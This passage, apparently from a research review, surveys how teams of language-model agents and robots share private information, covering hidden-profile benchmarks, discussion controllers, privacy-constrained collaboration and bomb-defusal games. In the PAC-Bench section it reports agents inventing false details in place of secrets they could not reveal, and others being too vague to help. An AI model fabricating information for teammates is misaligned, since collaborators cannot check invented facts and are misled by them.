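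Li and colleagues gave this task and two others to 96 people in groups of four. Each group had 15 minutes to chat by text. Participants earned $1 for a correct final answer and another $1 if the whole group chose it. The table compares these groups with teams of four GPT-4.1 agents on the same three tasks.

| Share choosing correctly | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
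|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at working out the answer when given all the facts, but worse at reaching it through discussion. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1.

Li and colleagues then ran 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families on all 65 tasks. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents who had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in teams and 98.1% alone with all the facts. A model's score alone poorly predicted its score in a team. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 75 percentage points lower in teams than alone with all the facts, and GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion.

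Li and colleagues chose these tasks to be misleading, so they are harder than most team decisions. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents solved it at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own facts. The 30.1% figure therefore describes teams whose first impression is wrong, and teams in general would probably do better. The instructions also made sharing harder by limiting agents to one or two sentences per message and not mentioning that the others had different facts. *CollabSim* (2026), a set of experiments on teams of language models, does tell agents in its hidden-profile prompt that other participants may have information they lack.

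### What gets the facts out

Li and colleagues tried many ways to improve the discussion, mostly with GPT-4.1 on their three original tasks.

| Change to the discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Ask agents to reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Tell agents that their facts differ | 36.7% |
| Ask agents to share everything | 46.7% |
| Tell one of the four agents to dissent | 49.2% |
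| *For comparison:* all the facts, no discussion | 73.3% |

Longer discussions didn't help much. The score rose from 10.8% after 5 rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. With only three tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance, but none of these scores came close to the score with all the facts.

The effect of dissenters depended on the model. One dissenter doubled GPT-4.1's score, but further dissenters lowered it again. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.9% on these tasks without a dissenter and 30.6% with one. A designer would therefore have to test each model before adding a dissenter.

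Larger HiddenBench teams mostly did worse. GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% in teams of three, 32.1% in teams of four and 2.3% in teams of seven. Teams of six did better than teams of five, but there were only five tasks for each of the larger sizes. Every member has a fact that the answer depends on, so a larger team also has more facts to share, and the lower scores don't show that extra members are harmful in themselves. If each fact is shared independently with probability 0.8, a team of three shares all of its facts 51% of the time, and a team of seven only 21%.

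Scores improved much more when the agents no longer had to choose what to say. In a test on 18 tasks, the researchers added everything each agent knew to its first message. GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%.

This result locates the failure. If a team can succeed only when all the needed facts come out, then

P(correct) = P(all the facts come out) × P(correct | they are out)

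When GPT-4.1 agents were forced to disclose their facts, they scored 92.6%, which estimates how often they succeed once all the facts are shared. To explain their original score of 3.7%, they would have to have shared all the facts only about 4% of the time. The agents could therefore combine the facts once they had them, but they hardly ever got them all into the discussion.

The low starting scores call for some caution. GPT-4.1 had averaged 32.1% over the 58 four-agent tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.0% over the whole benchmark, so the 18 tasks or the way of running them must have been unusually difficult. The size of the improvement is therefore less certain than the high final scores. Gemini's agents also seem to have failed for a second reason, which is that they didn't use some of the facts they had shared. When an extra agent summarised the discussion after each round, Gemini's score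 rose to 71.3%, even though the summary could contain only what the others had already mentioned. GPT-4.1 reached just 24.1% with the same help.

Li and colleagues also designed a short procedure that is less blunt than forcing agents to reveal everything. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each then summarises the strongest evidence and remaining doubts before voting. On the 18 tasks, this raised scores to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

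The procedure suits hidden profiles particularly well. The facts everyone knows favour the wrong option, so an agent looking for a reason against that option will tend to find it among its private facts. The researchers didn't test the procedure on decisions where the leading option is right. Searching for objections could do harm in those cases, as dissent did with Gemini.

### Whether newer models do better

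The original HiddenBench tests covered 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Babu and colleagues tested a newer one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the agents simply took turns to speak, its teams chose correctly in 43.1% of tasks. This is better than most of the older models, but far below the 95.4% its teams achieved when every agent had all the facts.

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on more realistic material from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, they looked for a minimal set of facts that settles the answer. They then compared one agent that had the whole set with a team whose members each had one fact. Splitting the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average. It fell by another 19.9 points when the members had to find their facts in the original documents.

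The gap appeared in all four fields but was smaller than in HiddenBench, probably because nobody chose these problems to create a misleading first impression. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, so nobody has shown whether those models bring out private facts more reliably.

### Asking for facts and volunteering them

An agent can get a fact into the discussion by volunteering it or by answering a question. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares the two with a puzzle. Two agents sit on opposite sides of a table and have to put each object in the right one of four bins. Each can reach only the two bins on its own side. Each has some of the rules, such as "these two objects go in the same bin", but doesn't know which ones the other has.

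The researchers trained small models on solutions from a planning program and tested them on 300 new games. They added a verifier that checked each proposed move against the state of the table, the earlier messages and what followed from the rules the agent knew. The results table gives success rates for a version of Llama 3.1 that writes out its reasoning, the model that did best with free communication.

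| What the agents can do | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and volunteer | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| Ask, and answer when asked | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Volunteer only | 37.0% | 65.3% |
| Neither | 38.3% | 54.3% |

Asking was more useful than volunteering. Without the verifier, 79% of the facts that agents volunteered were redundant when they could only volunteer, and 60% when they could also ask. An agent that asks only has to know what it is missing, while one that volunteers has to guess what its partner doesn't know. The worst-performing mismatched pair combined an agent that could only volunteer with one that could ask questions but could share its own rules only when asked. Because the first agent couldn't ask, the second could never share its rules, and the pair succeeded in 41% of games even with the verifier.

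Agents could also do well without communicating. A version of Llama 3.1 that didn't write out its reasoning solved 84.7% of games this way, mainly by trying bins until one worked. Thirty people also played with the best agents. They won 92% of games with an agent that could ask questions and volunteer information and 91% with a silent one, in about the same number of steps. But the silent agent made almost twice as many rejected placements (3.64 per game against 1.92), and people found it more confusing. They kept sending it about three messages per game although it never replied. Trial and error works here because a wrong placement only wastes a turn, whereas a wrong drug or evacuation route could harm people.

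Questions help only if an agent realises that it needs to ask. In the puzzle, an agent can see that its own rules don't determine where every object goes. But a village leader in the evacuation task has enough facts to reach a confident but wrong conclusion, so has no obvious reason to ask.

A question can also be too narrow. On Park and colleagues' finance problems, teams of Qwen3 models did worse when a coordinator questioned the members than when they simply took turns. The gap was 17.8 points when each member had one of the needed facts and 31.4 points when one member had nearly all of them, because the coordinator would ask that member for one thing and never get the rest. The extra loss disappeared when the researchers replaced the question with "It is your turn to contribute".

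### Groups that know they see different things

People pool information better when the task makes the differences between them obvious. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) recorded ten groups of four people building a Lego structure. Three "directors" each had a picture of a different side of the structure, but didn't know which side. The fourth person had no picture but was the only one who could touch the blocks. All four could talk and gesture freely, and the task ended when the three directors agreed that the structure matched their pictures.

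Nine of the ten groups succeeded, in about seven minutes on average, and the tenth failed after 54 minutes. The task was probably easier than a hidden profile because no shared facts pointed to a wrong answer and the group couldn't finish until each director had checked the result against private information. In the evacuation task, by contrast, four leaders can agree on East Town without anyone noticing a conflict. With ten groups and no comparison condition, the experiment cannot show which of these two features mattered more.

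Zhu and colleagues also gave language models written records of the speech, gestures and moves, and asked them to work out what the group had built. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real structure. By the end of the games, a small Qwen3 model averaged 0.67, while GPT-5 mini, with GPT-5 filling in its missing answers, averaged 0.25. An assistant that followed a group's work this poorly would be bad at judging which facts the group still needed.

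### Steering the discussion

Consilience, the method that Babu and colleagues propose, leaves the facts with the agents and controls who speaks and what they have to talk about. It works as follows:

1. After each message, every agent gives a probability for each option. A program uses these probabilities and the transcript to calculate six numbers: the group's uncertainty H, disagreement D, repetition R, new evidence G, length of discussion C, and early agreement without much evidence P.
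2. The program combines them into a score, where lower is better and the α's are fixed weights:

J = α_H H + α_D D + α_R R − α_G G + α_C C + α_P P

3. A controller picks one of four requests. It can have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, or give a fact that nobody has mentioned, or it can draw facts from an agent who has said little.
4. The program simulates all four requests and calculates the regret of the controller's choice, which is how much higher J ends up than after the best request. If the regret is above a threshold, the best request replaces the controller's choice.
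5. Requests about disagreement go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's, and requests for facts go to the one who has spoken least.

To set the threshold, the program sorts the regrets from n earlier discussions and takes the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 19 discussions and α = 0.1, k is 18. If the new discussion is statistically like the earlier ones, the controller's choice will stay within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee applies only to a single step and to the score J, so a team can stay within the threshold at every step and still choose the wrong option.

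The table shows the share of HiddenBench tasks that teams solved with the simplest controller, which follows fixed rules.

| Model | Taking turns | All the facts, no discussion | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.7% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2% | 82.6% | 93.3% |
| Mistral-24B | 46.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.1% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Average of 12 models | 26% | 70% | 83% |

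The statistical guarantee contributes little to these scores. Without the threshold step, the same controller averaged about 82% on the same 12 models. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for missing facts. When Babu and colleagues removed one kind of request at a time, accuracy fell most without the request to quiet agents and also fell substantially without the request for unmentioned facts. Both requests are based on the assumption that some agent has something new to say, which the agents had failed to assume on their own.

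Simulating four requests at every turn is also a lot of work when each agent has only one private fact. With forced disclosure and no controller, GPT-4.1 reached 92.6% on its 18 tasks. Consilience would have a clearer advantage in teams with too many facts to read out, which HiddenBench doesn't test.

### Discussion as a way to catch mistakes

Teams using Consilience usually beat agents who had all the facts but did not discuss them. On a second set of tasks, about group travel, even teams that simply took turns beat such agents (49.8% against 36.6%). Discussion must therefore help in some way besides sharing facts.

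Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, separated the two effects. In one task, a leader and two workers divide up ten jobs. Each agent sees its own resources and part of the team's, and the leader makes the final decision. A perfect plan scores 100 and an impossible one 0. The researchers tested the usual team, a single agent with all the facts, and a team in which everyone had all the facts and could still talk.

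| Model | Team, facts split | One agent, all the facts | Team, all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

For every model, the team with all the facts did best. Its lead over the fully informed single agent shows the benefit of discussion, and its lead over the ordinary team shows the loss from splitting the facts. For GLM-4.7 the two leads are about equal, so its ordinary team did as well as the single agent. Wang and colleagues read such cases and found agents noticing and correcting errors as they talked. But the models' internal reasoning had been switched off, so discussion may partly have made up for its absence. Models that check their own work before answering might gain less from discussion.

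Teams also lose more when it is less clear what to report. In another task, two agents choose a menu based on the available ingredients and the guests' tastes. When each agent received its part of this information as numbers, GPT-5.1 scored 95.6 in a team and 96.7 when a single agent had all the information. When the guests' tastes were given as incomplete descriptions in ordinary language, it scored 56.0 in a team and 90.7 alone.

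Teams can still combine facts badly after sharing them. Wang and colleagues gave some teams a program that calculates the best plan from what the agents believe. In the job-allocation task, the program's last plans for the GPT-5.1 agents would have averaged 96.7. The agents never adopted one exactly, and their own plans averaged 76.1.

### When telling everything is impossible or unwise

If teams fail mostly because facts stay private, sharing everything should help, but the channel may not allow messages that long. When Park and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's message limit on legal problems from 32 to 128 tokens (word fragments), the success rate rose from 55.3% to 78.6%. Doubling the limit to 256 tokens brought no further improvement, so a team may need only enough room for the relevant facts.

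Sharing too much can also make a team less likely to use those facts. In a set of tax problems, some team members had none of the facts needed for the answer. When these members had documents to read, they reported irrelevant material from them, and the team succeeded 21.2% of the time. When Park and colleagues deleted these members' messages and had the model decide again, the rate rose to 68.9%. Both transcripts contained the needed facts that the other members had reported. Goldman and Zilberstein's result assumes that every agent takes in everything it receives, which the model did not do here. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra messages distracted the model, contradicted the facts or just made the transcript too long.

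Privacy is a different obstacle, since an agent may have to keep a fact from a teammate that shares its goal. For example, a hospital's agent can help another hospital plan a transfer but may not be free to send it every patient's record. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 scenarios in which two agents with different owners produce something together, such as a schedule, while each follows rules about what it must not reveal. The table groups the results by the model that started the conversation.

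| Model that starts | Task completed, no privacy rules | Task completed, with privacy rules | Task completed and no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 71.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.0% | 41.3% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.8% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.3% | 46.3% | 18.5% |

Privacy rules lowered the completion rate for the two stronger models and slightly raised it for the other two, so the evidence that secrecy prevents success is mixed. Completing the task without breaking a rule was much harder for all four. About 75% of the worst leaks happened within an agent's first three messages, before it had worked out how to communicate without revealing the secret. Some agents were so cautious that their answers were too vague to use. Others made up details to replace the ones they couldn't reveal, which accounted for 41% of the failed tasks the researchers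 examined. An invented detail can do more damage than a missing one because the teammate can't check it and has no reason to doubt it.

A team can partly avoid the problem if only one agent has secrets, because the other agent can disclose everything and the one with secrets can work out the answer. The agents in PAC-Bench seem to have moved towards this arrangement without being told to. The agent with secrets asked a question in 58% of its messages, and the other agent asked none. When both had secrets, both asked questions about half the time. They took longer to meet the task's requirements, and many were still unmet when the conversation ended.

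## Whether agents can adapt to teammates with different senses

Teammates with different senses may be unable to share a fact even when they are willing and free to do so. The teams in the previous section differed only in what they had seen or read, so each member could understand any fact that another put into words. When teammates' senses differ, a message can also fail because it refers to something the listener cannot perceive, as when someone tells a blind colleague to cut the red wire. Or it can use a channel the listener lacks, as when someone shouts a warning to a deaf colleague.

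Different senses also weaken the safest move in the cat-and-dog game, removing the barrier, which works with any Bob who can see. Suppose Bob can either see or hear but not both, with equal probability. Alice can remove the barrier or get the animal to make a noise, and either action takes 5 points off the team's score. If she knows which sense Bob has, the team earns 10 − 5 = 5. If she doesn't, she picks the wrong action half the time and leaves him guessing, so the team averages ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 − 5 = 0. Even grounded information doesn't help Bob if he can't sense it. Over several rounds, Alice could use Bayesian inference to work out which sense he has from how he reacts.

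Early research on this problem used agents that learned a code together. In 2018 Evtimova and colleagues studied a referential game, in which one agent has to identify the object another has in mind. Their version used more than one modality and let both agents send messages. Agents that develop a code in training do not need to adapt to a stranger, so more recent work with language models is a better test of adaptation.

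### Three agents and one bomb

In *SANZARU*, Li, An and Du (2026), a different group from the one behind HiddenBench, gave teams of three language models a bomb to defuse. A team wins by cutting the right wire or wires and loses after one wrong cut. The roles are called Deaf, Mute and Blind, and software rules define what each agent receives and can send.

| Agent | Part of the task | Can send | Can receive |
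|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf | Sees the bomb | Speech and gestures | Gestures |
| Mute | Has the manual | Gestures | Speech and gestures |
| Blind | Feels the bomb and cuts the wires | Speech and gestures | Speech |

A gesture is a string of hand emoji from a set of 42, and the emoji have no agreed meaning at the start. When another agent gestures to Blind, Blind receives one blank per emoji. All three agents receive a description of what the others can and cannot do.

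In one of the simplest puzzles, the light is green and the wires are yellow, green and red, in that order. According to the manual, a green light means the red wire, a red light the yellow wire, and a yellow light the green wire. A team could solve it like this:

1. Deaf says that the light is green, lists the wires in order and proposes a code: one raised finger for wire 1, two for wire 2 and three for wire 3.
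2. Mute hears this, finds the row for a green light and works out that the red wire is wire 3. Mute holds up three fingers.
3. Deaf sees the gesture and says "Cut wire 3". "Cut the red wire" would not help, because Blind can't see colours.
4. Blind feels for the third wire and cuts it.

Without the code in step 1, Deaf might take Mute's gesture for a "yes" to some other question, and the team could cut the wrong wire.

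The agents act in a fixed order within each round, and a message to someone who has already acted arrives in the next round. Even with no misunderstanding, the exchange above takes two rounds if Blind acts after Deaf and three if Blind acts before Deaf. The simplest puzzles allow eight rounds, though the agents don't know the limit.

Li and colleagues built 120 bomb-defusal puzzles in seven families. They tested seven models on 72 of the puzzles, three times each, with three copies of the same model in every team. The teams defused 49% of the bombs. Gemini-3.8-Flash did best, with 86%, and Qwen-3.8-Flash did worst, with 20%. Nobody tested people on the same puzzles, so there is no human score for comparison.

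The last two columns of the table compare a team of three copies of GPT-5.6-Luna with a single copy that had every view, the manual and the cutters.

| Family | What makes it difficult | Average of seven models | GPT-5.6-Luna, team | GPT-5.6-Luna, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Only the relay between the three agents | 65% | 60% | 91% |
| Carving | The clue is a mark that has no name | 45% | 44% | 100% |
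| Flashing Light | The light changes colour every round | 26% | 11% | 100% |
| Flashback | The light flashes a sequence once, and agents can look back only three rounds | 29% | 33% | 41% |
| Shuffle Wires | The remaining wires change places after each cut | 71% | 81% | 93% |
| Haystack | The bomb is full of irrelevant parts that are fatal to touch | 45% | 30% | 100% |
| Bait | Writing on the bomb contradicts the manual | 65% | 33% | 100% |
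| All | | 49% | 41% | 90% |

GPT-5.6-Luna could solve most of these puzzles when it had all the information. The exception was Flashback, where the single agent also did badly, because it lost count of the flashes once the early rounds had dropped out of its history.

The largest gap is in Flashing Light and comes mainly from delay. The right wire depends on the light's colour at the moment of the cut. A single agent can look and cut in the same round, but a team needs two or three rounds to pass the answer along, so Mute has to look up the colour the light will have when the team cuts. In 107 of the family's 232 losses, the team made a cut that would have been right for an earlier round.

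The overall gap of 49 points therefore has several causes. Unlike the single agent, the team had to work with divided facts, a relay through three agents, delays and missing channels. Li and colleagues didn't test three agents with the same divided facts and ordinary speech, which would have shown how much the missing senses contributed.

Two comparisons within the families come closer to isolating the effect of a sense. In one Carving puzzle, only Blind can feel the unnamed mark, while in another, Deaf can see such marks on a keypad. Teams solved the first in 35% of games and the second in 56%. The second also needs a key press, but it allows four more rounds, which may explain part of the difference. In Bait, the same false invitation to push a fatal button appeared either in print that Deaf could see or in raised letters that Blind could feel. Success rates were almost the same, at 73%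 and 71%. Each of these figures comes from only 63 games.

### How the teams failed

Li and colleagues assigned one main cause to each of the 771 lost games by asking which single mistake, if corrected, would have prevented the loss.

Communication failures accounted for about 60% of the losses. Some teams never agreed on a code, and others had one but misread it. Sometimes an agent reported a fact to the teammate who didn't need it, and a few teams communicated well but too slowly. Reasoning errors accounted for about 25%, mostly because Mute named the wrong wire or the answer was out of date. In the other 14%, agents failed to act properly. In 83 games an agent had the right instruction but kept asking for confirmation, and in 26 an agent acted before there was an answer.

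The weakest teams mostly failed to establish a code. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the strongest team, usually established one, and 27 of its 30 losses were in Flashing Light and Flashback, the families that depend on timing and memory. It had therefore largely overcome the difference in senses, at least in this game.

The researchers also looked for five mistakes about a teammate's point of view, whether or not they caused the loss.

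| Mistake | Example | Share of lost games |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a guess about what a teammate meant | Treating an unexplained gesture as "yes" | 74% |
| Relying on an ability that a teammate lacks | Waiting for Mute to read out a rule | 67% |
| Not telling the teammate who needs to know | Describing the bomb to Blind but not to Mute | 54% |
| Forgetting that the bomb will change | Working out the wire for the present colour | 28% |
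| Using a channel that the teammate lacks | Speaking to Deaf | 19% |

All but 18 of the 771 losses had at least one of these mistakes. However, the researchers recorded the first four mistakes only in games that the team lost, so winning teams may have made them nearly as often.

The program recorded whether teams made the fifth mistake, using a dead channel, in every game. They made it in 11% of wins and 19% of losses. These figures imply that teams that used a dead channel at least once lost about 64% of their games, compared with about 49% for the others. The mistake is associated with losing but rarely decides a game, because the program tells the sender that the message failed and the sender can try another way.

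Some of these messages may have been deliberate. Because Blind gets one blank per symbol, an agent can send Blind a number by repeating a symbol that many times. In one game that a Gemini team won, Mute sent two symbols to mean wire 2. Gemini teams used dead channels in 12 of their 186 wins and in none of their losses.

Language models did most of this coding. Three copies of Opus 5, an Anthropic model, read each lost game separately, and any two of them agreed on the main cause 86% of the time. A fourth copy settled disagreements, and a person then reviewed nearly all of those cases. Nobody checked the games where the three copies agreed, and copies of one model may well make the same mistakes. The broad division into communication, reasoning and action is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

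### Codes that the teams made up

Deaf is best placed to teach a code, since Deaf can explain it aloud and both teammates can hear. Most teams settled on one symbol per wire, usually a hand with the matching number of raised fingers. Other teams used only "yes" and "no", and Deaf asked about one wire per round, which could take too long on a bomb with five wires.

Some codes were much more complex. In one game, a copy of GPT-5.6-Terra playing Mute spelled "GREEN ORANGE BLUE" in Morse code with 50 gestures. Nobody had proposed Morse, but Deaf recognised it and the team won in three rounds. In another game, the same model encoded the whole manual in 21 gestures using a private numbering scheme. Deaf mistook the numbers for letters, thought they spelled "THE" and spent the remaining rounds asking for more.

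These two games show why identical teammates are an easy case. Morse code worked without any agreement because both agents had learned it from the same human writing and thought of it. Copies of one model are more likely to think of the same code than models from different companies, so mixed teams might do worse. Li and colleagues leave mixed teams to future work.

They also gave the agents advice at three levels of detail. In the weak hints, which they used for the main results, they asked agents to consider what will reach the listener. In the strong hints, they also asked agents to agree on a small code before exchanging facts. The most detailed version, the "playbook", lists the channels by name, except for Blind's gestures, and includes instructions for Deaf to invent the code while the others wait. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6-Luna over 216 games at each level.

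| Advice | Success | Ran out of rounds | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 66 | 62 |
| Weak hints | 40.7% | 64 | 64 |
| Strong hints | 30.1% | 115 | 36 |
| Playbook | 20.8% | 134 | 37 |

None of the advice helped, and the most detailed advice halved the success rate. Teams with the playbook made fewer wrong cuts but ran out of time twice as often. The playbook's mistake about Blind may explain part of the drop. But the strong hints also lowered the success rate without containing that mistake, so settling on a code first probably contributed too, because it uses up rounds before anyone exchanges a fact. Prescribing a procedure may therefore do more harm than good when time is short. The study tested only one model, and others might respond differently.

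The ranking of the models is only partly informative. To save money, Li and colleagues turned off extended thinking for three of the seven, and these came fourth, sixth and seventh. When they let Qwen-3.8-Flash think without a limit, its success rate rose from 20.4% to 59.7%, which would have put it third. They also left out the most capable models available.

A deeper limitation is that the senses in this game are simulated. Every agent reads text, and the program replaces whatever an agent cannot perceive with the word "unreadable". Blind can still describe red and explain what seeing is, as any language model can. A robot with only a microphone has no such background information about heat readings. The agents also have exact information about which senses their teammates lack, whereas Stone and colleagues expected improvised teams to be unsure of this. The game therefore tests whether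 agents take known differences into account, but it doesn't test their ability to discover differences.

### One agent sees the device and another has the manual

Two related tests let both agents use ordinary language. They are based on *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the instructions for defusing it. The players differ in access more than in senses, since either could read the manual if they had it. But the player who sees the bomb still has to describe what they see in words the other can use.

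*COMMA* (Ossowski, Maqbool and colleagues, 2024) turned the game into ten kinds of puzzle, such as cutting wires and finding a way through a maze. A "solver" sees the puzzle and an "expert" has the manual. They get ten turns and may make three mistakes. Two copies of GPT-4o averaged 41.7% on a measure that gives credit for partial progress. The average rose to 69.0% when a person replaced the GPT-4o solver. The people were the researchers, who knew the puzzles, so ordinary players would probably score lower.

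A program that chose actions at random scored 18.7%, which was higher than the scores of three of the models. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning often tried to solve the puzzle alone instead of consulting their partner. Some models in the expert role also responded as if they could see the puzzle. All the models in this study are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

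*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) used the original game with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The bomb's clock kept running while the models were writing. Five models, each paired with a copy of itself, attempted ten bombs with three or four puzzles each, and none defused any. Ten pairs of people, nearly half of whom had never played before, defused an average of 2.8 of the same ten bombs. The conditions weren't identical, because the people talked aloud but the models typed.

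The time limit was only part of the problem. When the clock was stopped while the models wrote, two of the five defused one bomb each. On bombs with one puzzle, stopping the clock raised the average success rate from 9.5% to 24.4%. Parekh and colleagues had switched off extended reasoning to save time, which may have hurt the models even with the clock stopped.

Each model also worked alone with both the bomb and the manual. Most models did better alone than in a pair, so passing information through a partner caused some of the failures. Gemini 3 Flash did worse alone, which suggests that dividing the work can also help.

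One likely cause is that the models rarely notice when an instruction is ambiguous. In separate tests of single skills, they read letters and numbers on the bomb correctly 88.9% of the time, but when an instruction could refer to several parts of the bomb, they noticed this only 7.3% of the time. A partner who cannot see the bomb will often give such instructions without realising it, and only the one who can see it can object.

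Parekh and colleagues also paired different models, which Li and colleagues did not. Across all combinations on the single-puzzle bombs with the clock stopped, mixed pairs averaged 20.0%, compared with 24.4% for pairs of the same model. Each model played each role equally often in both groups, so the comparison is fair. The loss from working with an unfamiliar model is much smaller than the drop in score when separately trained Hanabi agents play together, presumably because these models share a language. But both kinds of pair did poorly, so the small gap is weak evidence of how well capable models would work together. The partners in this game could also say anything they liked, and mixed teams that have to invent a gesture code could lose much more.

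### Robots with different sensors

Reinforcement-learning studies can give agents sensors that produce different data. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) simulated two drones that chase moving targets and two observers that help find them. The drones and observers receive different observations and have different actions. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones can see it too, even if it is outside their own range.

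LeRoy and Kolb trained one set of agents in the ordinary way, with each agent learning separately alongside the same teammates. They trained a second set with teammates that kept switching between three learning algorithms, to get the agents used to variety. They then replaced one agent in each game with an agent trained by a fourth algorithm. The table gives average rewards with standard deviations.

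| Training | Teammates from training | With an unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Same teammates throughout | 125 ± 142 | 129 ± 154 |
| Changing teammates | 153 ± 157 | 175 ± 180 |

The ordinary agents did no worse with the unfamiliar teammate. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that the agents had learned the game and not just their partners' habits. That seems right for this game, but this game makes it easy to work with an unfamiliar teammate. The simulation passes an observer's sightings straight to the drones, so a drone never has to interpret a signal or know what an observer can sense. In this respect, the game is more like the Button Game than the original cat-and-dog game. The newcomer also had the same sensors as the agent it replaced, so the others had to adapt only to an unfamiliar policy, not to different senses.

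LeRoy and Kolb treat the difference between 129 and 175 as statistically insignificant because the scores vary so much between games. But the uncertainty of an average also depends on the number of games. With these standard deviations, about 106 independent games per method would be enough to make a 45-point gap significant at the usual 5% level. LeRoy and Kolb don't report how many games they averaged, so it remains unclear whether varied teammates help.

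A robot may also have to cope with a change in its own sensors. In *DC-Ada*, Alqithami (2026) considers four robots that share one policy, which was trained on robots that each had a laser rangefinder, a colour camera and a depth camera. In the hardest test, one robot has only the laser, one only the colour camera and one only the depth camera, while the fourth has all three but with a much weaker laser. The policy still requires a full set of readings, so the program fills in the missing ones with fixed values. As a result, a missing laser looks the same as open space in every direction.

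DC-Ada leaves the policy alone and gives each robot a small adapter that adjusts its readings before the policy uses them:

ô = o + f(o; φ)

Here o is the robot's list of readings, ô is the adjusted list, and φ stands for the adapter's settings. At first f is zero, so the adapter changes nothing. After every three games, the method does the following for each robot in turn:

1. Run a short trial with the current settings and record the team's reward R₀.
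2. Try eight random changes to φ, each in a trial with the same starting conditions.
3. Keep the best of the eight if its reward is higher than R₀. Otherwise, leave φ as it was.

The robots need to share only one number per trial, the team's reward, and never exchange observations. But testing adapters takes up about three quarters of their experience. With four robots, nine trials each and 125 steps per trial, one round of adjustment takes 4,500 steps, while the three games before it take at most 1,500.

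The table compares DC-Ada with the unadapted policy. "Success" means covering at least 75% of the map, rescuing two victims or delivering two packages.

| Task | Unadapted reward, full sensors | Unadapted reward, mixed sensors | Unadapted success, mixed sensors | DC-Ada success, mixed sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | 4,770.5 | 4,784.0 | 4.0% | 12.4% |
| Search and rescue | 16.0 | 16.1 | 12.5% | 14.7% |
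| Warehouse | 254.7 | 251.6 | 1.2% | 1.4% |

DC-Ada tripled the success rate in mapping, although the unadapted policy earned slightly more reward there. It made little difference in the warehouse, where even random changes to the adapters succeeded more often (2.0%). Rescaling the readings gave the highest reward in the warehouse but never reached the target in mapping with mixed sensors. Alqithami acknowledges that no method was best at everything.

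The threefold gain is weaker evidence of adapting to missing sensors than it appears. Removing most of the sensors hardly changed the unadapted policy's reward in any of the tasks, so the policy can't have relied on them much. In the mapping task, robots mark everything within a fixed distance as explored, whatever sensors they have. DC-Ada also raised mapping success to 8.8% when every robot had all its sensors, compared with at most 4.0% without it, so part of the gain must come from improving a weak policy rather than making up for missing sensors. A better test would use a task that the robots do well with full sensors and badly without them.

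DC-Ada also adapts each robot to its own sensors. It doesn't estimate what a teammate can perceive, and one designer controls all four robots. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration*, consider a robot that joins a team of strangers to tidy a simulated house. The team's robots differ in height, carrying capacity, battery life and whether they can pick things up.

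The new robot tells its teammates what it can do and asks what they can do. A language model generates a ranked list of possible jobs, such as exploring the bedroom, and the robot tells the others which one it intends to do first. If a teammate replies that it has already explored the bedroom, the language model selects the next job on the list.

With one kind of team, the success rate was 15.3% without a newcomer and 21.0% with this one. It was 19.9% with a newcomer that used a language model to plan step by step but didn't check its intentions with the others, and 15.6% with an older method that matches teammates to known types. The pattern was similar with two other kinds of team.

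Asking teammates what they can do is quicker than inferring it, but they must be able to answer. Liu and colleagues built an interface that translated each team's messages into a form the newcomer could use. The reported differences are also mainly in what the robots can do, not what they can sense. A robot could report a missing camera in the same way, but its teammates would still have to work out which messages would help it.

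### Robots from different teams on one pitch

Physical robots have played with unfamiliar teammates at RoboCup, the annual robot football championship. In its drop-in competitions, each team combines robots from different institutions, whose owners wrote their software separately. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) covers the contests from 2013 to 2015, which had 56 entries from 30 organisations and 38 games. The robots' individual playing times added up to about 85 hours.

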